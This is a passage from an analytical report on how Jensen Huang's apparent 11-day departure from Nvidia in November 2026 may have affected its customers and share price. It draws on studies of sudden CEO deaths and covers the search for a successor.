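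The researchers' explanation was that other companies trusted the executive less. If that applied to Nvidia, customers' doubts would have begun with the scandal, and Huang's departure might have eased them. His return could then do more harm than his absence. But Nvidia already sells to nearly all the biggest buyers of AI chips, so winning fewer new major customers would matter less to it than to most companies.

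The average effect of losing a chief executive can hide large gains and losses at individual companies. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) examined 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at American companies between 1980 and 2012. Over the four days around the announcement, share prices fell by an average of 1% relative to what would have been expected without the news, a statistically insignificant change. But in a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%.

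The effects of founders' deaths varied particularly widely. Shares fell 5.9% on average when the founder was under 59 and rose 7% when the founder was over 65. Huang, at 63, is between these groups. Profitability barely changed on average, but the initial share-price reaction helped predict which companies would do better or worse. The fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore some evidence that the company will do worse, although the scandal, the investigation and the wider market also affected the shares.

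Investors also seem to attach more importance to chief executives than they used to. *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) studied 240 sudden deaths of chief executives between 1950 and 2009. Share prices fell by an average of only 0.9% on the day, but reactions in both directions grew markedly larger over the period.

Losing a founder may hurt a company's future products more than its current orders. DeStefano and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lee and colleagues in which companies produced 43.8% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, after a professional manager replaced a founder who had died suddenly. If Nvidia followed that pattern, customers would have more reason to worry about its chips in 2029 than about the racks they had already ordered.

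None of these studies looked specifically at suppliers whose products were sold out. In a shortage, customers are less likely to leave because they may have nowhere else to go, and when one does leave, another takes its place. Nvidia could therefore lose goodwill for some time before its sales suffered. The studies also mostly concern permanent departures, so their estimates are probably too high for an 11-day absence. But few of the companies studied could have depended on one person as much as Nvidia did on Huang. John C. Coffee Jr., a corporate governance expert at Columbia Law School, told Cameron that Huang had seemingly refused to create a number two.

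### Customers and the succession after November 17

Kress told CNBC on the day of the results that hyperscalers wanted more of Nvidia's available capacity. "They are all continuing to be with us," she said of the company's customers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity* (2026). An interim chief executive would be unlikely to say otherwise, but a large customer could easily have contradicted her.

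A small search of news from November 18 to early December found no customer that gave Huang's exit as its reason for choosing AMD or Google, or for canceling or postponing an Nvidia order. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the search didn't focus on new AMD or TPU contracts, and companies seldom announce canceled orders, especially when they still need chips from the same supplier.

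Meta's December negotiations with Crux AI and Google Cloud come closest to testing whether Huang's exit caused customers to switch. They became public after the exit, but Meta had been discussing TPUs with Google for a year, had reportedly signed one rental contract in April, and was short of computing capacity. Huang had also been back for more than a week by December. His resignation might have made the talks happen sooner, but Meta had enough reason to want the chips anyway.

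The search for a new chief executive barely got started. By November 14, the Financial Times had reported that directors had contacted Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm. The board said it hadn't formally engaged any candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026). Three days later, the board announced that the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles would lead the search, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Retains Heidrick & Struggles to Lead Permanent CEO Search* (2026).

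*11 names to watch in the Jensen Huang succession search* (Scribner, 2026) listed AMD's Lisa Su and Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian as possible successors. The list was speculation, but it shows how little customers could know that week about who would lead Nvidia. A buyer worried about the leadership had good reason to wait for the board's choice before changing suppliers, and the board chose Huang on November 23.
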